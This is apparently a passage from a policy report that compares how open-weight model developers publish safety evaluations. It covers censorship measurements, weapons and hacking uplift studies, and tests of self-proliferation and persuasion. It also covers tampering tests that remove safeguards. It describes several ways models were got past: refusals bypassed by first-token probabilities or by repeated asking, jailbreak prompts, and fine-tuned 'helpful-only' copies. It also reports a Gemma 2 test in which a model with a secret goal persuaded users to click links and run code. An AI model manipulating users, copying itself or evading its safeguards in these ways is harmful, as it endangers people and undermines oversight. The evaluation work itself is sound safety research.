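*InfoOps Bench* (2026) makes a related comparison with newer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving 50 well-documented claims critical of China. Compliance fell by 55 points for V4 Pro and by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested. A few of the 50 claims are open to dispute, including one on Taiwan's independence, but far too few to explain V4 Flash's 78-point drop.

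*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of other models, without using a list of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 deviated on 100 questions about China but not on 100 about the United States. Most of the comparison models were Western, so a deviation isn't necessarily an error. The study found no such deviation in a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon, which suggests that some of the original R1's behaviour came from DeepSeek's service. CAISI's results with downloaded weights show that the service can't fully explain the behaviour of DeepSeek's models in general. Differences between model versions may partly explain why the two sets of results differ, since China Media Project (2025) cites data in which R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model to that date.

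There is some evidence that these models contain information they don't state. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses them to study how to draw it out. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on Taiwan includes a reminder to convey the official position accurately. That is closer to deception than a plain hallucination is, but a model that has only ever learned one answer could also reason this way.

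American models also show political distortion. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that refusals to write critical flyers and poems varied with the country concerned. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, including ones from Meta, Google and DeepSeek, on five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive laws. It ran the tests from Australia (Fortune, 2026), so no restrictive local law applied to the user.

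Meta reported in its Llama 4 launch post that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. DeepSeek and Alibaba could publish similar figures for their own models without accepting CAISI's list of narratives. Pan and Xu have made all 145 of their questions public, so a developer that disagreed with the scoring could release its model's answers for others to judge.

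## Weapons, cyberattack and autonomy testing

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no results for hacking, weapons knowledge or the model's ability to act on its own. Google published results on all three for Gemma 2 in 2024, but only on weapons knowledge for Gemma 3 in 2025. It tested Gemma 3 less, arguing that a thorough test of a stronger model often covers weaker ones. Meta used similar reasoning for some of Muse Glimmer's risk ratings. This argument was easier to accept when open-weight models were further behind the best closed ones.

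### Questions, tasks and experiments with people

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest way to test for dangerous capabilities. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used public set, has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), 1,273 of them concern biology and 408 chemistry, and each has four possible answers.

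The questions cover background knowledge, such as how to handle pathogens, and most are harmless in themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that models therefore rarely refuse to answer them. The toolkit also gets an answer from a model that would refuse, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and taking the highest. The score then reflects what the model knows, with little influence from its refusal training.

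A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

Amazon's closed model Nova Premier scored 84% on the biology questions and 66% on the chemistry questions. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 79% of the biology answers and 55% of the chemistry answers.

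In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on its closed models, Google describes the knowledge that such questions test as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, at least for a model that can't look up what it doesn't know, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could guide someone through real laboratory work.

Hands-on tasks test whether a model can use its knowledge. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, it has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Success is good evidence of skill, although simulated networks often lack the defenders and alarms of real ones. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

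The result of an uplift study is a difference between two success rates:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the model} - \text{success rate without it}$$

The people without the model need internet access, since a real attacker would have it. These studies are expensive, especially for weapons, where experts have to judge whether a written plan could work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts. Each attack plan received four to six expert evaluations.

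Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 31 people attempt a task with a model and 31 others attempt it without, and about 40% succeed overall. By the usual statistical standard, the difference between the groups counts as significant only if it exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{31}} \approx 0.24$$

or 24 percentage points. A model that raised the success rate from 30% to 50% would fail this test more often than it passed. "No significant uplift" therefore means that a study did not detect an effect, and readers need to know how large an effect it could have detected.

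### Llama 3's hacking tests

Meta's cyberattack uplift study of Llama 3 405B had 62 employee volunteers, half of them security experts. Each worked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. Novices benefited slightly, but the volunteers overall showed no significant gain. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in more detail than the main Llama 3 report.

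Comparing people with themselves removes some of the variation between individuals. But everyone used the model second, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, or tiredness could have made it look less helpful. Success rates also varied widely, and the researchers state that they could have detected only large effects. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Llama 3 405B did not greatly improve its users' hacking ability in an hour. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, or a larger one for people who had weeks to learn how to use the model.

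Meta also ran automated tests, which need no human volunteers:

| Test | Set-up | Result for Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 250 test cases with simulated victims | Moderately persuasive, but less successful than GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B |
| Autonomous attack | Stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows virtual machine | Failed to exploit the target effectively or keep its access |
| Exploiting software flaws | Very small programs with deliberate weaknesses | Best of the models tested, 23% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |

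For the phishing test, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3 so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This is sensible for open weights, because users can also remove the refusals. One language model played the victim and another judged the result. Four people also rated ten conversations per model on a five-point scale, with averages of 2.62 for Llama 3 405B, 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B. The human and automated scores were strongly correlated ($r = 0.89$). That supports the judge's ratings of persuasive skill, but real people may not react as the simulated victims did.

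Meta ran the ransomware test without fine-tuning Llama 3 or giving it more elaborate tools, so the failure shows only the model's limits in a fairly simple set-up. Meta published the automated tests, which outsiders can run on newer models, but left the manual parts out of that release, so repeating the study with volunteers would take much more work.

### Llama 3's chemical and biological study

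Meta describes a second uplift study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Teams of two people with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The control teams had only the internet, while the others could also use Llama 3. Experts scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

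The design is much closer to the actual danger than a multiple-choice test because it measures whether the model helps people who lack expertise, and compares them with people who can search the web. However, a written plan doesn't show whether the people who wrote it could carry it out in a laboratory, and a real attacker would have far longer than six hours. A model might help most during the weeks spent working out why experiments failed.

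Meta reports its conclusion without the teams' scores, so readers can't tell whether the two groups did equally well or the teams with Llama did better by a margin that wasn't significant. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta generally publishes no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for Llama. Even so, Meta's comparison is stronger evidence on weapons than Google published for Gemma 2, 3 or 4.

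### Gemma 2 on hacking, self-copying and persuasion

Google published more figures on the other risks. In *Gemma 2*, it compares the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, with two of its own closed models:

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
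| Hack the Box challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, complete tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, separate steps | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Gemma 2 solved nearly half of the easiest hacking challenges, almost three times as many as the earlier CodeGemma 7B, but only one of the harder ones. Google left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access, so these scores aren't comparable with other developers'. Google also tested whether the model could spot vulnerable code. The model was right 72% of the time on the SecretPatch dataset, but scored close to chance on the other three datasets Google discusses.

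Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and obtains the money or computing power to keep the copies running. Google tested Gemma 2 on ten self-proliferation tasks, such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. The model completed none of them from start to finish, not even the easiest, which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. When Google tested the steps separately, the model completed about half.

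Google also estimated how much help, in bits, an expert would have to give a model for it to finish all the tasks. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Gemma 2 needed 12,462 bits and Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046. This measure shows progress that a count of completed tasks does not, since none of the three models completed any.

The persuasion tests used people recruited online. In one, participants chatted with the model as if catching up with an old friend. Afterwards, 80% reported a personal connection and 75% said they would talk to it again. In another, participants thought they were talking to a learning assistant, but the model had a secret goal. It persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link, 9% to find someone's email address and 11% to run unreadable code in their browser.

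Those figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Google acknowledges that participants in a paid study may trust whatever the researchers show them, and it did not report how many would have clicked a link in an ordinary message. It did include a comparison in a test where the model asked people to donate part of a £20 bonus to charity. The amount they offered did not differ significantly from the amount offered by people who had not talked to a chatbot.

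In the persuasion test on factual questions, Gemma 2 moved participants 18 percentage points towards the right answer when it argued for that answer. It had almost no effect when it argued for the wrong answer, whereas human persuaders moved participants 23 points towards the wrong answer. Together, these results suggest that Gemma 2 was pleasant to talk to but not unusually good at manipulation.

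Google gave much less detail on weapons. It tested the model's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with its own multiple-choice questions, and its knowledge of chemical hazards with questions written by outside researchers. It described the model's knowledge as "low" and gave no score.

### Google's reasons for testing Gemma 3 less

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and calls for rigorous risk assessment. It says it ran a smaller set of tests because, as a rule of thumb, thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It therefore reserves detailed tests for models that might present a heightened risk.

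Google made an exception for weapons knowledge and repeated its CBRN questions, because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. It again described the model's knowledge as low, without giving a score. "Low" could mean close to the roughly 25% that guessing would produce on four-choice questions, or well above that but below an expert's score. A WMDP score would have let readers compare Gemma 3 with other companies' models.

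Google also expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available, an argument it had made for Gemma 2 as well. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Wan and colleagues at Meta make a similar claim about phishing, judging Llama 3 unlikely to pose a greater risk than publicly available alternatives.

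### What the newest releases disclose

Google said it tested Gemma 3's weapons knowledge because the model had improved at science, and it had a stronger reason to test Gemma 4's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model's score rose from 42.4% for Gemma 3 to 84.3% for Gemma 4. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on the command line, it rose from 4% to 36%. Neither benchmark measures dangerous skills directly.

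Google claims that Gemma 4 underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its Gemini models, and Google DeepMind repeats the claim in the model card. For Gemini 2.5, those evaluations included multiple-choice CBRN questions and open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which experts assessed. If Google did the same for Gemma 4, it hasn't published the results. It summarises results only for content safety. Google also dropped the sentence about a negligible effect on overall risk without replacing it with another assessment.

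| Release | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Uplift study, result in words | Uplift study and automated tests | Phishing scores |
| Gemma 2 | Knowledge "low", no score | Scores on several tests | Scores on several tests |
| Gemma 3 | Knowledge "low", no score | No result | No result |
| Gemma 4 | No result | No result | No result |
| Muse Glimmer | Six knowledge and laboratory benchmarks | Rating inferred from Muse Spark | Loss-of-control rating inferred from Muse Spark |

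Meta discloses more about Muse Glimmer than Google does about Gemma 4. Mistral's refusal chart for Large 4 shows how the model behaves rather than what it can do. The model's gains in cyber defence are more relevant to its capability for cyberattack, because some of the same skills, such as finding vulnerabilities, are useful to attackers.

Dombrowski and colleagues surveyed what other developers had disclosed by July 2025, three months after Meta released Llama 4. They report that Meta mentions CBRN evaluations of its models but not the methods or results. This understates what Meta disclosed for Llama 3, where it described its method at some length, but readers cannot check a claim that says only that testing took place. For Qwen2.5, Dombrowski and colleagues found only a brief test of how often the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. They found no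 safety evaluations from DeepSeek, but they overlooked the safety section in its first report, which did not test for dangerous capabilities.

### Relying on a stronger model's results

Google's own data partly support its rule of thumb for Gemma 3. Gemma 2 did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the self-proliferation steps and on both sets of hacking challenges where either model solved any. From Gemini's results alone, a reader would have correctly guessed that Gemma 2 could not copy itself to another machine without help.

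General ability doesn't always predict a particular dangerous skill, so testing only the stronger model can underestimate the risk from a weaker one. In Meta's phishing test, Qwen2 72B was judged significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B, a model more than five times its size. Yet people had rated the larger model higher in ordinary conversation, at 1262 against 1187 in the Chatbot Arena scores reproduced in *Gemma 2*. The phishing victims were simulated, so the difference might not hold with real people.

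The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar mismatch within cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro matches Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 on short, separate hacking tasks but falls below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model, on a long simulated attack. Its score on the short tasks would have been a poor guide to its performance on the long one, which is another reason to doubt the cyber rating that Meta inferred for Muse Glimmer.

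The rule also depends on the stronger model's results being reassuring. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 had not reached its critical level for CBRN risk, but it found the model's technical answers accurate and detailed enough to potentially lower some barriers for attackers with few resources. Google also keeps control over how people use Gemini, so an open model somewhat weaker than Gemini could still be more dangerous to release.

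A test of the released weights does not measure skills that further training could add, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in its own tests.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The marginal-risk argument depends on what else is available, and AISI has measured this for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve 18 of them, while 8 would normally take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

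AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released less than 7 months earlier |
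| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the long attack as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of this kind. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show that these models could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

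Refusals barely affected AISI's results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a short task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Even with its original weights, this model could have scored well on a refusal test while its refusals provided little protection.

The gap is similar on general measures of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, or four months.

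Other evidence suggests that the gap is wider for the most difficult attacks. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. AISI also cautions that its four-to-seven-month estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

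None of this directly measures the gap between open and closed models in biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that frontier models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems, and it puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If the gap in biology is similar, open-weight models would reach that level within a year of closed ones, but confirming this would require testing the open models themselves.

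### Is the added risk still negligible?

The premise of the marginal-risk argument is usually still true for a small model. When Google published the Gemma 4 report, two stronger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were already available. An attacker with enough money and hardware would probably have chosen one of those.

A model's size matters to attackers who lack the hardware to run a large one. In Google's own table of human preference ratings, the largest Gemma 4 model scores 1451 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 1456, a difference smaller than the margin of error. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as Gemma's. A compressed copy of the Gemma model needs only about 19 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer. Ratings of ordinary answers don't show that the two models are equally good at hacking or biology. But if a small model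 does come close in those areas, more people can use that capability, even though the small model is no more capable than the best one attackers could already download.

Developers of the strongest open-weight models can't use the argument, because no stronger open model exists. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, and AISI had selected DeepSeek V4-Pro as another candidate. If the leading developers publish no capability tests, developers of weaker models are comparing their models with a risk that nobody has measured.

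The argument also works badly over a series of releases. These are scores from Epoch AI's index for five open-weight models:

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

No step is larger than four points, which is less than the uncertainty in each score. Any of these developers could have described its release as a small change from existing models. But over 11 months the steps add up to more than nine points, which is larger than the average gap between open and closed models. A fixed threshold, such as a set score on a weapons or hacking test, would catch this gradual rise, which a comparison with the previous release would miss.

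The argument best supports skipping the most expensive tests, since it would make little sense to recruit dozens of weapons experts for every small model, especially one that does badly on simpler tests. But it is a poor reason to skip cheap tests such as WMDP, which is public. Google also already had its own weapons questions from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Once AISI had built its simulated network, a full run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2. Even Ai2, a non-profit with far less money than Google, reports a WMDP score for Olmo 3.

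## Tests of models whose safeguards have been removed

Refusal rates, such as those Mistral published for Large 4, describe a model as its developer released it, but altered copies are common. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counts 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Hundreds of such copies appeared after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Tampering evaluations estimate what such copies can do.

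### Why a refusal score is not an upper limit

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) identifies two limits of testing a model by sending it prompts. Testers may miss the prompts that produce the worst answers, and they can't fully assess the realistic risks of open weights, because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt.

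Let $h(m, x)$ be the harmfulness of the answer that version $m$ gives to prompt $x$. A refusal test runs the released version $m_0$ on a set of test prompts $T$. An attacker can use any prompt from the much larger set $X$ and any version from the set $M$, which contains the released model and every altered copy the attacker could make. Then

$$\max_{x \in T} h(m_0, x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} h(m_0, x) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M,\; x \in X} h(m, x)$$

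Better jailbreaks bring the first quantity closer to the second, but they don't show how far away the third is, because that depends on what the model knows and what further training could teach it. A tampering evaluation tests a few members of $M$. Its result is a lower bound on the third quantity, because a more skilled attacker might make a more dangerous copy, but it is usually a much closer bound than a jailbreak test gives.

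Testers can remove the model's refusals, add harmful skills, or do both. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports a phishing test in which Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, which has no refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that a developer may have to make such a version specially, because models are often trained to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without the refusals. A helpful-only model shows what the released model would do if it never refused, but not what it could do after more training in biology or hacking.

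### The safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much difference refusals make in models of different sizes. They first estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" $E$ by multiplying its accuracy $a$ on the WMDP questions by its compliance rate $c$, the share of openly dangerous questions that it answers. The safety gap is the difference between the altered and released versions:

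$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{altered}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

The compliance rate for biology comes from 283 questions about biological weapons, and a language model judges whether each answer complies. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a single test with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

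The tests covered five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The released models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the versions without safeguards answered up to 95%.

Accuracy $a$ stays about the same, so the gap is roughly $a(c_{\text{altered}} - c_{\text{released}})$, where $c$ is the compliance rate. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the gap is $0.9a$, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. These values are only illustrative because compliance rates differ between models, but the measured gap also grew with model size.

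The effective capabilities of the released models, by contrast, stayed roughly constant as size increased, because the larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A reader who saw only those results would think that the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter models could give an attacker about the same amount of help. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other released models.

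The measure probably understates the effect of model size. WMDP accuracy includes correct guesses, so even a model that guessed every answer at random would have an effective capability of almost 0.24 at 95% compliance. Correcting for guesses suggests that the smallest Llama could answer about 40% of the questions without guessing, and the largest about 80%. The gap then doubles from about 0.36 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, instead of growing by half.

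Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure could also overstate the danger. A model may do well on the harmless multiple-choice questions and still answer the dangerous, open-ended ones poorly.

The researchers also tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and again found that accuracy and the safety gap both increased with size. Two families are too few to show that this always happens. The Llama models also came from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so size wasn't the only difference between them. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers used a compressed copy and only one of their two ways of removing safeguards.

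Removing a model's safeguards can make it less useful, which might put off some attackers. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. The other method hardly changed quality. Because the damage depends on the method, developers can't rely on it to deter attackers.

Refusal training affects whether a model answers, but has little effect on the information it has learned. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data should narrow the gap between results with and without safeguards, because the model wouldn't learn that material. Casper and colleagues report mixed evidence. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, while another found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which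 makes these results hard to compare. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from looking up the missing information. In one study, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI has published the most detailed tampering evaluation of an open-weight model, though it is not one of the six developers compared here. In July 2025, it delayed the release of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for more safety testing. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous test of open weights should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify them.

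OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b unaltered and found that it did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. "High" is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

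OpenAI made, but did not release, versions of gpt-oss-120b that complied with harmful requests and had extra training in biology or hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget. Few criminals have anything like OpenAI's training system, so a reassuring result against such an attacker is more convincing than one against an amateur.

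These are the main results, with OpenAI's closed model o3 among the models tested:

| Test | What it involves | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on laboratory experiments | Average human score, 40% | All models scored higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | All models beat the first score, none the second |
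| ProtocolQA | 108 open-ended questions on errors in published procedures | Median expert, 42%; expert consensus, 54% | All models scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | All models scored lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | Breaking into software to find a hidden file or code | o3 | The altered gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points lower |
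| Simulated networks | Five complete attack scenarios | No human comparison | No model completed any, even with hints |

A single biology test would have been misleading. The models did better than an average person or most experts on two of the tests, but worse than experts on the other two, which required them to find and correct errors in a laboratory procedure and explain the answer in their own words. gpt-oss also can't read images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

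OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights. It did not run the equivalent test for self-improvement, because it thought High was plausibly within reach only in the other two areas. It also cautions that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools could raise them. This caution becomes more important over time, because people can apply improved methods of training and using models to weights they have already downloaded.

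### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its method from the AI evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It saw an early draft of OpenAI's research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an altered version of another model, o4-mini. It was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It looked only at whether the method would find dangerous capabilities, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

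The review improved the tests. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model was classified as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data on laboratory procedures, which gave the altered model a fairer chance of doing well.

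METR was less satisfied with the definition of High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it considers test results, possible attacks, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them.

gpt-oss did worse than experts on ProtocolQA, but readers can't tell what score would have stopped the release. METR asked only for OpenAI's criteria to be clear; it did not ask to judge whether they were right. Without clear criteria, OpenAI could change its standard for a later model and outsiders couldn't notice.

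The review was also not fully independent, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with a confidential draft, but says its conclusions stayed the same. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider actors with more resources than those in the definition. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes its own weights.

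### A baseline that moved during the tests

OpenAI's second question was how gpt-oss compared with other open models, and the answer changed during testing. OpenAI first used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as its main comparison. SecureBio found that an altered gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an unaltered R1-0528 on biology tasks, but worse than o3.

Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. If OpenAI had compared the same gpt-oss model with only R1-0528 a few weeks earlier, the evidence would have pointed more towards the opposite conclusion.

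Özcan and colleagues object that this approach relies on "a moving target" that is tied to internal frameworks and lacks external oversight. The oversight claim is slightly overstated, since outsiders did review the method, though none had a say in the release. The moving-target objection is more convincing, because such comparisons miss a gradual rise in risk over many releases.

OpenAI did not rely on the comparison alone, because it had separately concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level. It published the comparison in some detail but did not publish its thresholds for that level.

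The comparison also favored gpt-oss. On long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss could search the web, and OpenAI tested it both with and without the extra training. The models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had neither web search nor extra training, although OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals. These models came close despite the disadvantage, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing. But the comparison may have underestimated what altered copies of them could do.

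A developer who asks OpenAI's second question about cyberattack today would be comparing its model with far more capable ones than OpenAI had available. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete any of the five simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The two tests are too different to compare directly.

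### Who else reports tampering tests

Casper and colleagues checked how many developers had reported anything similar. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose models that year. They read the technical report and model card for each organisation's most downloaded model. The ten families were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5.

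| Subject | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its altered copies | 0 of 10 |

Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing. DeepSeek-R1 supports this caution, because its safety results appeared months after its weights. But an unpublished tampering test doesn't help someone decide whether to use the model. The table doesn't assess quality, so a single sentence about filtering counts as a mention.

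The selection includes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google, but none from Meta, Mistral or Ai2, so it can't show whether those three ran tampering tests. Meta's phishing test of a helpful-only Llama 3 shows that partial tests can exist outside the sample.

In a later review of more models, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, don't account for the risks that open weights add. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1–4). Only one family met all four, and most met none.

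That result suggests that suitable tests are scarce well beyond the ten families in the earlier table. However, it summarises four criteria together, so it is not a count of tampering tests. The two reviews also aren't fully independent, because Casper co-wrote both.

Tampering tests would be hard to compare even if more developers reported them. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Casper and colleagues note that the designers of safeguards often report that a model withstands thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers test such safeguards, the best ones last for only several hundred training steps. Two developers could both state that their model "resisted tampering" after trying attacks of very different strength. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers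 could build superficial safeguards that happen to pass their own tests.

A useful report would therefore state what kind of attacker the developer had in mind, how much effort it spent, and what the altered model could do afterwards. OpenAI gave much of this information for gpt-oss. Few developers could copy its whole approach, which used its own training system and data from human experts. But all six developers compared here could run a smaller test with the Safety Gap Toolkit, which is public and can test models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight processors. That is about ten times the size of the largest Gemma 4 model.

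## OLMo and Tülu: safety evaluation with open data and code

Ai2 publishes more of its ordinary safety testing than the other five developers do, though its safety benchmarks for Olmo don't include a tampering evaluation. It gives a separate score for each test and releases the training data, the evaluation code and copies of the model from each stage of training.

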